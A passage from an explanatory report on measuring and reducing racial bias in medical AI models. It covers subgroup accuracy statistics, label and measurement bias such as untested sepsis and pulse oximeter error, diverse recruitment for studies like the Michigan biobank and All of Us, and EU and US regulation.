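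Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes data quality a legal duty. As Tsalidis and colleagues summarise it, the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems must be as representative, error-free and complete as possible. The article doesn't set a minimum ratio for any group, so developers will have to argue that their data are representative enough for the tool's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. These include medical devices, so the later date should apply to most high-risk diagnostic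 AI. The duties on these tools could also be narrower than Article 10 suggests. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written before the text was final, describes a mechanism for limiting the Act's requirements where medical device laws already impose equivalent ones.

The amendment also addresses an obstacle to audits in Europe, where data on racial or ethnic origin have special legal protection. A new Article 4a lets organisations process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. They must show that they need the data, replace names and other direct identifiers with codes, and delete the data afterwards. The permission covers developers of other AI tools as well as providers of high-risk systems.

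## Measuring accuracy by racial group, and why the results can mislead

To measure a model's accuracy by racial group, researchers run it on patients whose data weren't used to train it and calculate the same measures for each group. The usual ones are AUC, calibration, sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag). An overall figure can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the test patients, a fall in its accuracy from 80% to 60% lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

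*Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes a typical test of this kind. Adler and colleagues built models that predicted depression from 650 people's movements, phone use and sleep. The best model was moderately accurate overall, but its predictions skewed toward higher risk for people who were Black, older, female or on low incomes. Looking for the reason, the researchers found that the model predicted lower risk for people who used their phones heavily in the morning, a pattern that held for young adults but not for people aged 65 to 74. The model also predicted lower risk for people who moved around more, but among people from low-income households, more movement was linked to higher risk.

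### Small groups and wide margins of error

A sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if the test included 50 people with the disease, and about 2.5 points if it included 1,000:

margin = 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of people with the disease)

Patients without the disease don't count towards this number, so a test needs far more patients than the formula gives. If 5% of patients have the disease and 5% belong to the group, a test needs about 20,000 patients to include 50 group members who have it. A large comparison group barely helps. With 50 ill patients in one group and 1,000 in the other, the margin for the difference between two sensitivities near 80% is about 11 percentage points.

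In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined six collections of echocardiograms, or heart ultrasounds, to see whether public datasets can support such tests. Only one already reported patients' race or ethnicity, and the researchers obtained this information for two more. Only one of the six, from a Boston hospital, had labels for aortic stenosis, the heart valve narrowing they wanted to study. Of its 599 labeled scans, 505 came from White patients and 27 from Black patients.

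The Boston dataset comes with three ready-made test sets of 120 scans each. The table shows how well SAMIL, a model trained on the same dataset, did on each one. Balanced accuracy here is the share of scans the model classified correctly at each of three severity levels, averaged across the levels.

| Group | Scans in the three test sets | Balanced accuracy in each | 95% interval for the average |
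|---|---|---|---|
| White | 105, 100, 106 | 73.8%, 70.5%, 76.8% | 62.7% to 83.8% |
| Black | 5, 4, 4 | 33.3%, 83.3%, 66.7% | 0% to 100% |
| Asian | 6, 7, 7 | 62.5%, 58.3%, 44.4% | 33.3% to 100% |
| Latino | 4, 8, 3 | 100%, 100%, 66.7% | 33.3% to 100% |

An interval from 0% to 100% gives no information about the model's accuracy for Black patients. Feeney and colleagues found no statistically significant racial gap, but with so few scans they would probably have missed even a very large one.

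They also tested PanEcho, a model trained at Yale. Its AUC for Black patients was a perfect 1.00 in all three test sets, yet the interval again ran from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the test patients. Samples drawn from perfectly ranked patients would also score 1.00, so the low values probably come from samples that contained only sick or only healthy people. Since PanEcho came from another hospital, the researchers could have tested it on all 27 scans of Black patients at once. Sixteen of these showed some stenosis, so a sensitivity of 80% would still have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

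Another of the datasets is more promising. It has scans from 4,579 patients, about 760 of them Black, but no diagnoses attached to the images, so researchers would have to work those out from the patients' medical records.

### Unequal scores from a sound model

A gap in accuracy between groups can also appear when the test includes plenty of patients and the model has no flaws. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, one that gives every patient exactly the right risk for the information available, will generally score differently in different groups. This happens because the scores depend on who is in each group as well as on the quality of the predictions.

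Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 10% or 50%. A model identifies each patient's risk correctly, and doctors flag everyone at 50%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, but B has more at high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Patients with a 50% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Patients who fall ill | 180 | 300 |
| Sensitivity | 100 of 180 (56%) | 250 of 300 (83%) |
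| Specificity | 720 of 820 (88%) | 450 of 700 (64%) |

The model seems to fail group A when judged by sensitivity and group B when judged by specificity. These gaps do not reflect an error in the model, and more training data from either group would not close them.

Equal scores can also hide a fault. Suppose the model wrongly gives a third of B's high-risk patients a risk of 10%. It then flags only 167 of the 300 people in B who fall ill, a sensitivity of 56%, the same as in A. An auditor who compared sensitivities would find no gap, even though the model misses 83 people it would have flagged with correct risk scores. Checking calibration would expose the problem, because 20% of the patients in B with a predicted risk of 10% would fall ill.

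For this reason, Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a weighted comparison to the usual one. The auditor chooses a characteristic that might explain the gap, such as age or predicted risk, and weights the whole population to match one group on that characteristic. If the model performs equally well in the weighted population and in the group, the difference in that characteristic can account for the gap. In the first version of the example, weighting A's patients so that half are at high risk raises A's sensitivity from 56% to 83%, the same as B's.

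The method can also hide a model's flaws. Suppose a model predicts poorly for people over 70 because its training data included few of them, and one racial group is older than the other. Weighting by age would make the gap between the racial groups disappear, even though better training data would have helped the older group. A well-calibrated model can still rank patients poorly, as the breast cancer formula for Black women did, so good calibration isn't enough either.

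Pfohl and colleagues applied their approach to American census survey data, dividing people by race and ethnicity. When a model predicted who earned over $50,000, differences in people's other characteristics explained much of the variation in accuracy between groups. Those differences explained much less when a model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race as an input for that task improved predictions for nearly every group. Neither task is medical, but the results show that accuracy gaps between groups can have different causes.

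All of this assumes that the test data represent the target population. If they don't, a test can miss errors completely. For example, a study might enroll every ill member of group B but only half of the healthy ones. Among people with a true risk of 10%, there are 10 ill people for every 90 healthy ones, but the study would have 10 for every 45, an apparent risk of about 18%. A model trained on these data will overestimate risk for group B in ordinary use, but it will still look well calibrated if the test patients come from the same study.

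### A higher AUC for Black patients

Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that scored better for Black patients than for White patients, the opposite of what developers usually worry about. The model predicts which surgical patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions months after an operation. Its data came from 24,040 patients in Michigan, of whom 89% were White and 5% Black. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004). A second model, for patients who had not recently taken opioids, had AUCs of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, but that gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.075).

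The researchers think this happened because Black patients' risks were more spread out. AUC is based on comparing pairs of patients, and a pair is easy to rank when one patient has a very high risk and the other a very low one. For example, suppose 26% of patients in each of two groups have the outcome. In the first group, half the patients have a 2% risk and half have a 50% risk. In the second, half have a 20% risk and half have a 32% risk. A model that predicted every patient's risk exactly would have an AUC of 0.81 in the first group but only 0.58 in the second.

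The Michigan data fit this account. Black patients reported a wider range of pain before surgery, and their neighborhoods varied more in disadvantage. Ladhania and colleagues see this as a possible sign of upstream bias, which enters the data before a model is trained, for example through unequal care or inaccurate measurement. Unequal care could produce the higher AUC by leaving some Black patients in much worse health than others by the time they reach surgery, which would spread out their risks and make them easier for the model to rank.

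To test this, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who had similar characteristics. The AUC for the matched White patients rose to 0.88 with one match and 0.89 with two, and the racial gap was no longer statistically significant. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics explain much of the gap. The figures suggest that these characteristics explain less than half of it, because the gap shrank from about 0.07 to 0.04 or 0.05. Matching also discarded most of the White patients, which makes any gap harder to detect.

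The study doesn't establish that bias caused the differences between the patients. Black patients were also younger, with a median age of 48 compared with 56, a gap that may have nothing to do with unequal care. The researchers had no measure of each patient's access to care, and they acknowledge that errors in the recorded outcome could have contributed.

Such errors are plausible because the outcome was based on filled prescriptions, and Ladhania and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have worse access to opioids. Suppose doctors readily renew prescriptions for Black patients who already took opioids before surgery, but often refuse new prescriptions to those who develop lasting pain afterward. The records would then show persistent use mainly among the existing users, who are easy to identify in advance. The AUC would rise because the cases that are hardest to predict would be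 missing from the recorded persistent users.

Despite its high AUC for Black patients, the model had lower specificity for them at the same cutoff, so it wrongly flagged a larger share of those who would not go on to long-term use. Those patients could suffer if doctors responded by prescribing less pain relief. Ladhania and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports AUC by group also report a matched comparison.

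### Untested illness recorded as health

Label bias is harder to detect when it comes from unequal testing, because the same error affects the training data and the test data. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals. They paired patients by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgently someone needs care. White patients received tests at a 4.5% higher rate, according to TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI*. The researchers think this is partly because the hospitals were less likely to admit Black patients.

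Developers commonly count untested patients as not having the disease. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 White patients and 100 of every 1,000 Black patients have sepsis, but doctors test 90 of the White patients who have it and only 80 of the Black patients who do. If the tests are accurate, the records will show sepsis rates of 9% and 8%, and a model trained on them will predict a lower risk for Black patients. The model will look well calibrated for both groups when developers evaluate it on more records from the same hospital. If it correctly flags one of the 20 Black patients with sepsis whom doctors didn't test, the evaluation will count that as a false alarm.

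Excluding untested patients would remove the false "healthy" labels, but the model would then learn only from patients who looked ill enough to test and could be inaccurate for the rest. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) propose keeping the untested patients and estimating how likely each one is to be ill. Their method adapts expectation-maximization, a standard technique for incomplete data. It uses the current model to estimate the missing diagnoses, retrains the model on the known diagnoses and those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize.

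The estimates use race as well as vital signs, because the amount of testing differed by race. A strictly race-blind approach would have made it harder to correct for that difference.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on artificial data and on a sepsis task, and report that it reduced the difference between groups without lowering the AUC. TechTarget describes a test in which the researchers deliberately relabeled some ill patients as untested and healthy. After the correction, a model was still not very accurate, telling patients with sepsis from those without it in roughly 60% of cases. But it did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data, and noticeably better than without the correction.

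Researchers could check those results because they had created the errors and knew the right answers. In ordinary records, nobody knows which untested patients were ill. A hospital could find out by testing a random sample of patients doctors would not normally test, but this would be expensive and some patients would refuse.

The best-known case of a misleading outcome is the algorithm mentioned earlier, which underestimated Black patients' needs because it used future costs as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues identified the problem in 2019. A better measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with actual costs could easily have missed the bias. The result comes from one algorithm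 at one medical center, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Errors in the inputs can have the same effect as errors in the outcome. The Star Tribune reports that studies have found pulse oximeters miss three times as many cases of low blood oxygen in Black patients as in White patients. A model given a reading of 93% for a patient whose true level is 88% will underestimate how ill that patient is. Testing by race should reveal more missed cases among Black patients if the outcome comes from a blood sample, but not if the developers define low oxygen by the oximeter's readings, because the missed cases will then be absent from the test.

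FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the current US guidance, recommends testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that is more, should be "darkly pigmented". The guidance is not legally binding, and companies may not be following it. According to Sleep Review, researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's public summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color and found that only 25% of those published since 2016 contained any of the terms.

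The FDA proposed much larger studies in January 2025. Under its draft, each study would include at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, MedTech Dive reports. The darkest group would therefore have at least 38 people. If an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the margin of error for that group's average would be about 2 points with two volunteers and about half a point with 38.

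The FDA's 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, has not replaced the 2013 guidance and is still marked "not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the draft is a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year. Once the guidance is final, the FDA intends to publish a list of oximeters whose labels say they work comparably across skin tones.

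Recruiting more people will not help if the accuracy measure hides the problem. As with the glucose predictions, a small consistent error hardly changes the standard measure, root mean squared error, and it changes even less if only some volunteers have that error. Suppose an oximeter's errors have a spread of 2 percentage points. On average, it is right for eight light-skinned volunteers but reads 1 point too high for two dark-skinned ones. Its root mean squared error for all ten is 2.05, compared with 2.00 if it had no skin-tone bias. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices that the English health service gave to COVID-19 patients, confirmed that differences by skin tone large enough to matter in practice could barely change the measure. The current international standard uses only this measure and calls for ten participants, with no requirements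 on skin tone. A 2025 draft of a new version calls for 24, six of them from the three darkest categories, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*.

*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* tested three oximeters and found no convincing evidence that skin tone affected their readings, though it could not rule out a small effect. Readings were too high more often in older patients and in those with low oxygen, and random errors were large enough to hide a modest bias. *Performance of Wearable Pulse Oximetry During Controlled Hypoxia Induction* also found larger errors at low oxygen levels. As true levels fell from 100% to 60%, an Apple Watch's root mean squared error rose from 2.27% to 7.26%. None of that study's participants were in the two darkest of its seven skin-tone categories, so it can't show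 whether errors increase more for people in those categories.

### Outcomes that vary more in some groups

Even with accurate measurements, a group's outcomes may be harder to predict because they vary more. Fields, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare* that this happens to Black Americans, and call it racial heteroscedasticity, after the statistical term for unequal variance. In their view, racism causes stress that affects health, but Black Americans differ greatly in how much racism they and their families have experienced. A model given only a person's race can't account for those differences. They suggest this may be why brain-scan models trained entirely on Black participants still predicted less accurately for them.

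This is a hypothesis, but a later study found that variation does differ between the groups. *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models* compared 844 Black and 3,892 White participants in the ABCD study of American children. Of 36 behavioral measures, 27 varied significantly more among Black participants and three varied more among White participants. The results for brain scans were less consistent. Measurements of brain activity tended to vary more among Black participants, while scans of the brain's wiring more often showed the reverse. Most of the scan differences disappeared when the researchers adjusted for income, head movement, study site, group size and the number of comparisons together.

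The researchers also simulated two groups in which the predictor and the outcome had the same relationship but different amounts of variation. This was enough to make one group's predictions look worse. For example, suppose each unit of a predictor raises the outcome by 0.5 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictor | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of everything else that affects the outcome | 1 | 1.5 |
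| Mean squared error of the best model | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual outcomes | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The model's average error is larger in group B, but its correlation is also higher because the predictor has a wider range in that group. This is one way accuracy measures can disagree, as they did in the brain-scan models. Similarly, a wider range of risk can raise the AUC in the opioid study.

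Fields and colleagues are right that unequal variance violates an assumption of linear regression, but this is less damaging than it may sound. In ordinary regression, it makes the usual margins of error wrong without pushing the estimated slopes up or down. The model in the example has the right slope for both groups, but a doctor should be less confident in its predictions for group B. A tool that shows the same margin of error for every patient would be misleading.

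To explain some of the extra variation, Fields and colleagues propose measuring racism-related stress directly and recording whether a Black American's family has been in the country for generations or arrived recently. Neither paper tests whether these data would improve predictions. The imaging study covers only one group of children, so its results may not hold for adults or other health outcomes.

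### What a perfectly representative sample would leave in place

Test data that matched a hospital's patients exactly on race, age, illness and every other characteristic would prevent the kind of selection bias in which a study enrolls too few healthy members of one group. But it could still include too few patients from small groups to measure accuracy precisely. If a group makes up 2% of patients and 10% of its members have the disease, a representative sample of 10,000 includes only about 20 ill members of that group, and a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. Enrolling 1,000 members of the group instead of 200 would cut the margin to about 8 points, but would make the sample less representative.

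The differences in patient mix would remain too, because they exist in the population. A representative sample would give more reliable estimates of the 56% and 83% sensitivities in the earlier example, but it would not bring them closer together. It would also give a better estimate of how much more one group's outcomes vary, without making the extra variation easier to predict.

Using the records of every patient a hospital has ever treated, instead of a sample, would not fix label bias or faulty measurements. If the hospital fails to test some of its Black patients for sepsis, both sets of records will have the same gaps, and recalibration can't fix this if it relies on the same records. For oximeter readings, accuracy depends on whom the manufacturer recruits for its studies, not on whom the hospital recruits.

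## Correcting the data: recruiting differently and adding new sources

Researchers can correct a shortage of people from one group before a model is trained, either by recruiting more of them or by adding records that other hospitals already hold. Recruiting costs far more than using existing records, but it gives researchers more control over who is in the data. Adding records from other hospitals brings in differences between hospitals in their patients, equipment and record-keeping.

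### Moving recruiters between hospitals

Large studies usually recruit at several hospitals, whose patients differ in race and age. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets*, propose moving staff and money between hospitals as results come in. They tested the idea in a simulation based on nine American health systems, most in the South.

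The method needs a target mix. Theirs was the US population in 2022, divided by age band, gender, race and ethnicity into 80 combinations, such as Black non-Hispanic women aged 18 to 44. For each health system, a program then estimates what share of new recruits will fall into each combination:

estimated share = (starting count + recruits in that combination so far) ÷ (all starting counts + all recruits so far)

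If the investigators know nothing about a health system, they start each combination with a count of 0.5, for a total of 40. If 10 of the first 100 recruits then belong to one combination, its estimated share is 10.5 ÷ 140, or 7.5%. Investigators who know the demographics of a system's patients can use them to set the starting counts.

Every quarter, the program searches for how to divide recruiting effort so that the whole cohort, including people already enrolled, would come closest to the target. The health systems then recruit, and the program updates its estimates with the people who joined before the next search. The main measure of distance from the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the D in the Jensen–Shannon formula given earlier, which is 0 for a perfect match.

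The researchers simulated the recruitment of 10,000 people over five years and repeated each simulation 100 times:

| Recruitment plan | Distance from the US population |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, starting with each system's demographics | 0.1157 |
| For comparison: all patients at Wake Forest, the most representative system | 0.1199 |
| Fixed plan based on a pilot sample of 1,000 from each system | 0.1206 |
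| Adaptive, with no starting information | 0.1257 |

Even with no starting information, adaptive recruitment did better than plans that ignored demographics, such as giving every system equal resources. But it ended further from the target than the fixed plan. In this simulation, knowing each system's demographics at the start helped more than adjusting the plan along the way. Most hospitals could supply that information from their records.

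The best plan relied mainly on the Mayo Clinic, the University of North Carolina and Duke University, although Wake Forest's patients were closer to the national mix than those of any of the three. About 4.5% of Mayo's patients are Black, compared with 24% at each of the other two, so an even split between Mayo and either of them gives about 14%, the national figure. No plan could have done the same for Asian Americans, who make up 6.5% of the target population but at most 2.6% of the patients in any of the nine systems. Unless Asian patients join more readily than others, the study would need to add a hospital outside those systems.

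Adaptive recruitment can also fail if recruiting at a hospital changes who joins next. For example, the few willing members of a minority group might all join early, leaving mostly majority patients to recruit later. When Borza and colleagues simulated this feedback, their method stopped beating the simpler plans once the effect passed roughly 5% to 25% a quarter, depending on its direction and the starting information. They did not train any prediction models on the simulated cohorts, so the gain in accuracy from a closer match is unknown.

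### Where the Michigan biobank lost people

The main simulations assumed that every group is equally willing to join, but this was far from true at the University of Michigan. The Michigan Genomics Initiative is a biobank, a store of DNA samples linked to medical records. Its recruiters originally approached adults waiting for surgery, who had time to talk and were having blood drawn anyway. In *Respecting Autonomy And Enabling Diversity*, Spector-Bagdady, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared everyone the medical center treated between 2012 and 2019 with the surgical patients eligible to join and with those who enrolled.

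The published percentages are hard to compare because 18% of all patients, but only 4% of eligible ones, had no recorded race or belonged to a small category. This accounts for much of the apparent rise in the White share from 69.8% to 86.7% at the eligibility step. The table below leaves those patients out and recalculates the shares among people recorded as White, Black or Asian:

| | All adult patients | Eligible | Enrolled |
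|---|---|---|---|
| Total number | 1,242,826 | 95,206 | 67,687 |
| White | 85.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Among eligible patients, 47.6% of Black patients and 48.1% of Asian patients declined to enroll, compared with 26.4% of White patients. If every group had agreed at the same rate, about 7.3% of those enrolled would have been Black and 2.2% Asian. If recruiters had instead approached a cross-section of the medical center's patients, and each group had still refused at its actual rate, about 6.6% would have been Black and 4.2% Asian. Refusals therefore reduced the Black share of the biobank more than recruiting before surgery did, but the reverse was true for the Asian share. The losses at the eligibility stage would be even larger if race was missing more often for minority patients, as it is in national data.

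Spector-Bagdady and colleagues could not find out why people declined. The consent materials were available only in English, which may have discouraged some patients. The researchers also had no record of whom the recruiters approached, so some patients who appeared to decline may never have been asked.

The Black patients who enrolled lived in less disadvantaged neighborhoods than the medical center's Black patients as a whole. The White patients who enrolled lived in slightly more disadvantaged neighborhoods than its White patients as a whole. Even if the biobank reached the right share of Black participants, they might not be typical of the Black patients it was meant to represent.

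The University of Michigan has since added at-home saliva kits and a project called MY PART, which aims to recruit a nationally representative group, according to its *Study shows how bias can creep into medical databanks*. It also changed the racial and ethnic categories that patients can choose. *To weight or not to weight?* reports that the biobank has also recruited through diabetes and mental health clinics.

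These changes make more people eligible, but response rates to wider invitations can be low. UK Biobank mailed more than 9 million invitations to enroll about 500,000 people, and its volunteers were healthier than average. *Diagnostic yield of genetic screening in a diverse, community-ascertained cohort* describes a study that invited 40,857 people, of whom 26% were African American and 13% White. Only 3.3% of the African American invitees enrolled, compared with 12.3% of the White invitees, so African Americans made up 12% of participants. At those rates, a study would have to invite 3.7 times as many African Americans as White people to enroll equal numbers. *Evolving demographics of eligible patient population can impact enrollment* suggests investigators may need to oversample groups that are less likely to join.

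### All of Us

The largest American effort to recruit under-represented groups is All of Us, the NIH program that supplied data for the breast cancer and antidepressant studies described earlier. It has enrolled more than 888,000 people, according to its *Funding and Research Partnerships*, and in June 2026 it released data from 747,000 of them to researchers.

In that release, 56% of participants reported being White, compared with about 90% in the Michigan biobank. Tang, Samarakoon and colleagues also report in *2025Q4R6 v9 Data Characterization Report* that 79% were not Hispanic, close to the 81% in the census figures that Borza and colleagues used. About 4% identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another category. But 63% were female, and Tang and colleagues urge caution in generalizing from the data to the US population.

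When NIH (2026) announced the release, it said that 86% of participants came from historically under-represented communities. This figure is more prominent but less informative about race, because those communities include women, older adults, people with disabilities and rural residents. The program's original list, in *Diversity and inclusion for the All of Us research program*, also included people with low incomes, little schooling or poor access to medical care.

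All of Us has reduced enrollment and data collection because it has lost most of its funding. Its budget was $541 million in 2023, according to the advocacy coalition Friends of All of Us (2026), and the program expects $122 million in 2027. In *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure*, Denny (2026), who runs the program, still listed a goal of 1 million participants by the end of 2026, but the count of 888,000 is well short of that. Denny also named re-engaging existing participants as a priority for the year. Other NIH institutes and federal agencies have contributed about $106 million, some of it to enroll specific populations.

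Even a large and diverse database may have too few similar people for a particular study. Spector-Bagdady, in *Even with New EMR Release from 'All of US,' the United States*, points out that geneticists often need many participants with similar ancestry and may still have to combine several databases, which means converting the records to a common format and reconciling different consent rules. In her team's research, most geneticists wanted to use data from people of non-European ancestry, but their choice depended mainly on which data were available.

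### What US rules require

American rules promote broad recruitment in some kinds of research but set no racial quotas. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires NIH-funded clinical research to include women and members of minority groups unless there is a good reason not to, and cost does not normally count as one. Investigators must also design large treatment trials so that they can test whether a treatment's effect differs between groups.

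In August 2025, the NIH director announced that the agency would change its approach to research on health disparities, according to Research!America's *Timeline of Administration Actions* (2025). This statement of priorities can influence which studies receive funding, though it cannot repeal the 1993 law.

The FDA's rules on recruitment are less settled. A 2022 law required the agency to mandate diversity action plans for certain late-stage trials and other pivotal studies of drugs and devices (RAPS, *FDA issues diversity action plan draft guidance*). In these plans, companies set enrollment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age, and describe how they will meet them. The details are in the FDA's June 2024 draft, *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*.

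The FDA removed the draft from its website in January 2025, days after President Trump issued an order against diversity programs (AJMC, *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials*). The agency later began restoring deleted documents under a court order (AgencyIQ, *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*). In July 2025, *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Guidance Must Return To US FDA Website* (Sutter, 2025) reported that a court had ruled the draft must go back online.

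Companies do not have to submit the plans while the restored guidance remains a draft, because the submission deadline depends on the FDA issuing final guidance, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. In January 2026, the agency also reissued separate guidance on enrolling women in trials without the earlier version's references to gender and diversity, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references*.

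Eligibility rules can change a study's racial mix without mentioning race. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* covers new advice on patients' physical condition, laboratory results and the waiting time after earlier treatment. Many healthy Black people have white blood cell counts below the usual normal range, so a strict laboratory cutoff would exclude them.

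These rules don't cover much of the data behind health AI. A company that trains a model on existing hospital records doesn't recruit participants, so it has no enrollment to plan.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Developers who use existing patient records can try to fill gaps by combining data from several hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how well this works for different racial groups. They used data from the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each in eICU, a database of American intensive care records. The share of Black patients at these hospitals ranged from under 2% to 52%.

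For each hospital, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from another hospital or from the same one, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group. In a second experiment, they added patients of only one racial group from the other hospital, up to 1,000, though few groups had that many.

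Adding data often raised overall accuracy without helping every group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved the model for Black and White patients but nearly always made it worse for those recorded as "Other". At another, overall accuracy rose but accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably, even when the added data came from that hospital's own patients.

The researchers tried three ways of predicting which additions would help a group: how much an addition raised the group's share of the data, how many of its members the other hospital could supply, and how closely those members resembled the group's patients at the original hospital. To measure resemblance, they trained a second model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, which is harder when the patients are similar. In the main analysis, none of the three measures had a statistically significant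 relationship with the change in accuracy. With one type of neural network, all three did for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

Small test sets make these results less conclusive than they seem. At the hospital with the lowest share of Black patients, a test set of 400 would include about six Black patients, so one extra error would lower accuracy for that group by 17 percentage points. The researchers averaged over five rounds of training and testing, which helps, but they could still have missed a real benefit of a few points. They also ran the experiment on records from a Boston hospital, but two of the paper's tables list the same results under different racial groups, so the Boston results are hard to use.

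A better predictor was what Tan and colleagues call mean discrepancy:

mean discrepancy = |share of the group that the model flags − share of the group that has the outcome|

Suppose 10 out of 100 Black patients have the outcome and a model flags 16. At least six of those flags must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 94%. But a low discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If the model flagged 10 patients who didn't have the outcome and missed the 10 who did, the discrepancy would be zero but accuracy would be only 80%.

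When an added hospital reduced a minority group's discrepancy, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This helps explain why a hospital's racial makeup was a poor guide. A hospital with many Black patients may have a much higher or lower rate of the outcome than the hospital where doctors will use the model, in which case its data will push the model's predictions in the wrong direction.

Tan and colleagues recommend adding the hospital that reduces the discrepancy most. To apply this rule, a developer must train a model with each candidate hospital's data and know the group's outcome rate at the hospital that will use the tool. A developer who also knows which individual patients had the outcome could compare the models' accuracy instead, so the rule is most useful when only the rate is available.

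The researchers then combined added data with recalibration. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data:

| Group | Recalibrated? | Best choice | Median choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
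| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining added data with recalibration generally works best. The two can complement each other because well-chosen data can improve what a model learns about the predictors, while recalibration corrects the overall level of predicted risk. With the best choice of data, the combination gave the largest gains for White and "Other" patients. For Black patients, it did slightly worse than added data alone, but the difference was small compared with the uncertainty.

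The paper also states that recalibration improved the worst outcomes, but the table shows no such improvement for Black and "Other" patients. A likely reason is that the researchers fitted one adjustment for everybody, using 200 patients who would have been mostly White in nearly every case. An adjustment that suits White patients can make predictions worse for a group with a different rate of the outcome.

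The real difference between the best and worst choices is probably smaller than it appears, because the researchers identified them from the test results. If 12 additions differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best would still appear, by chance, to raise accuracy by about 4 points and the worst to lower it by about the same amount. The results for Black patients without recalibration look much like this. A developer should therefore choose a data source using one set of patients and measure the benefit on another.

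### Enrolling one group or several

Investigators planning a new study to fill a gap face a similar choice between adding one group and adding several. With a budget for 2,000 participants, they could enroll 2,000 Black patients, or 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients. Enrolling only Black patients gives more precise estimates for that group, because halving their number makes the random error about 1.4 times as large.

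The drawback, as with the single-group cohorts described earlier, appears when a developer merges the new study with older data. Suppose the older dataset contains only White patients from hospital X, 10% of whom have the outcome, and the new study enrolls only Black patients at hospital Y, where the rate is 15%. The gap between the two rates has several possible sources:

observed difference = difference between racial groups + difference between hospitals + difference between devices + difference between years

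The data show only the total difference of 5 percentage points. Doctors at Y may diagnose the condition more readily. If so, White patients there would also have a rate of 15%, but the study did not enroll any White patients at Y. A race-aware model trained on the merged data would attribute the whole difference to race, and would then overestimate the risk of Black patients at X. Statisticians call this confounding. Enrolling 20,000 Black patients at Y instead of 2,000 would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 15% more precise.

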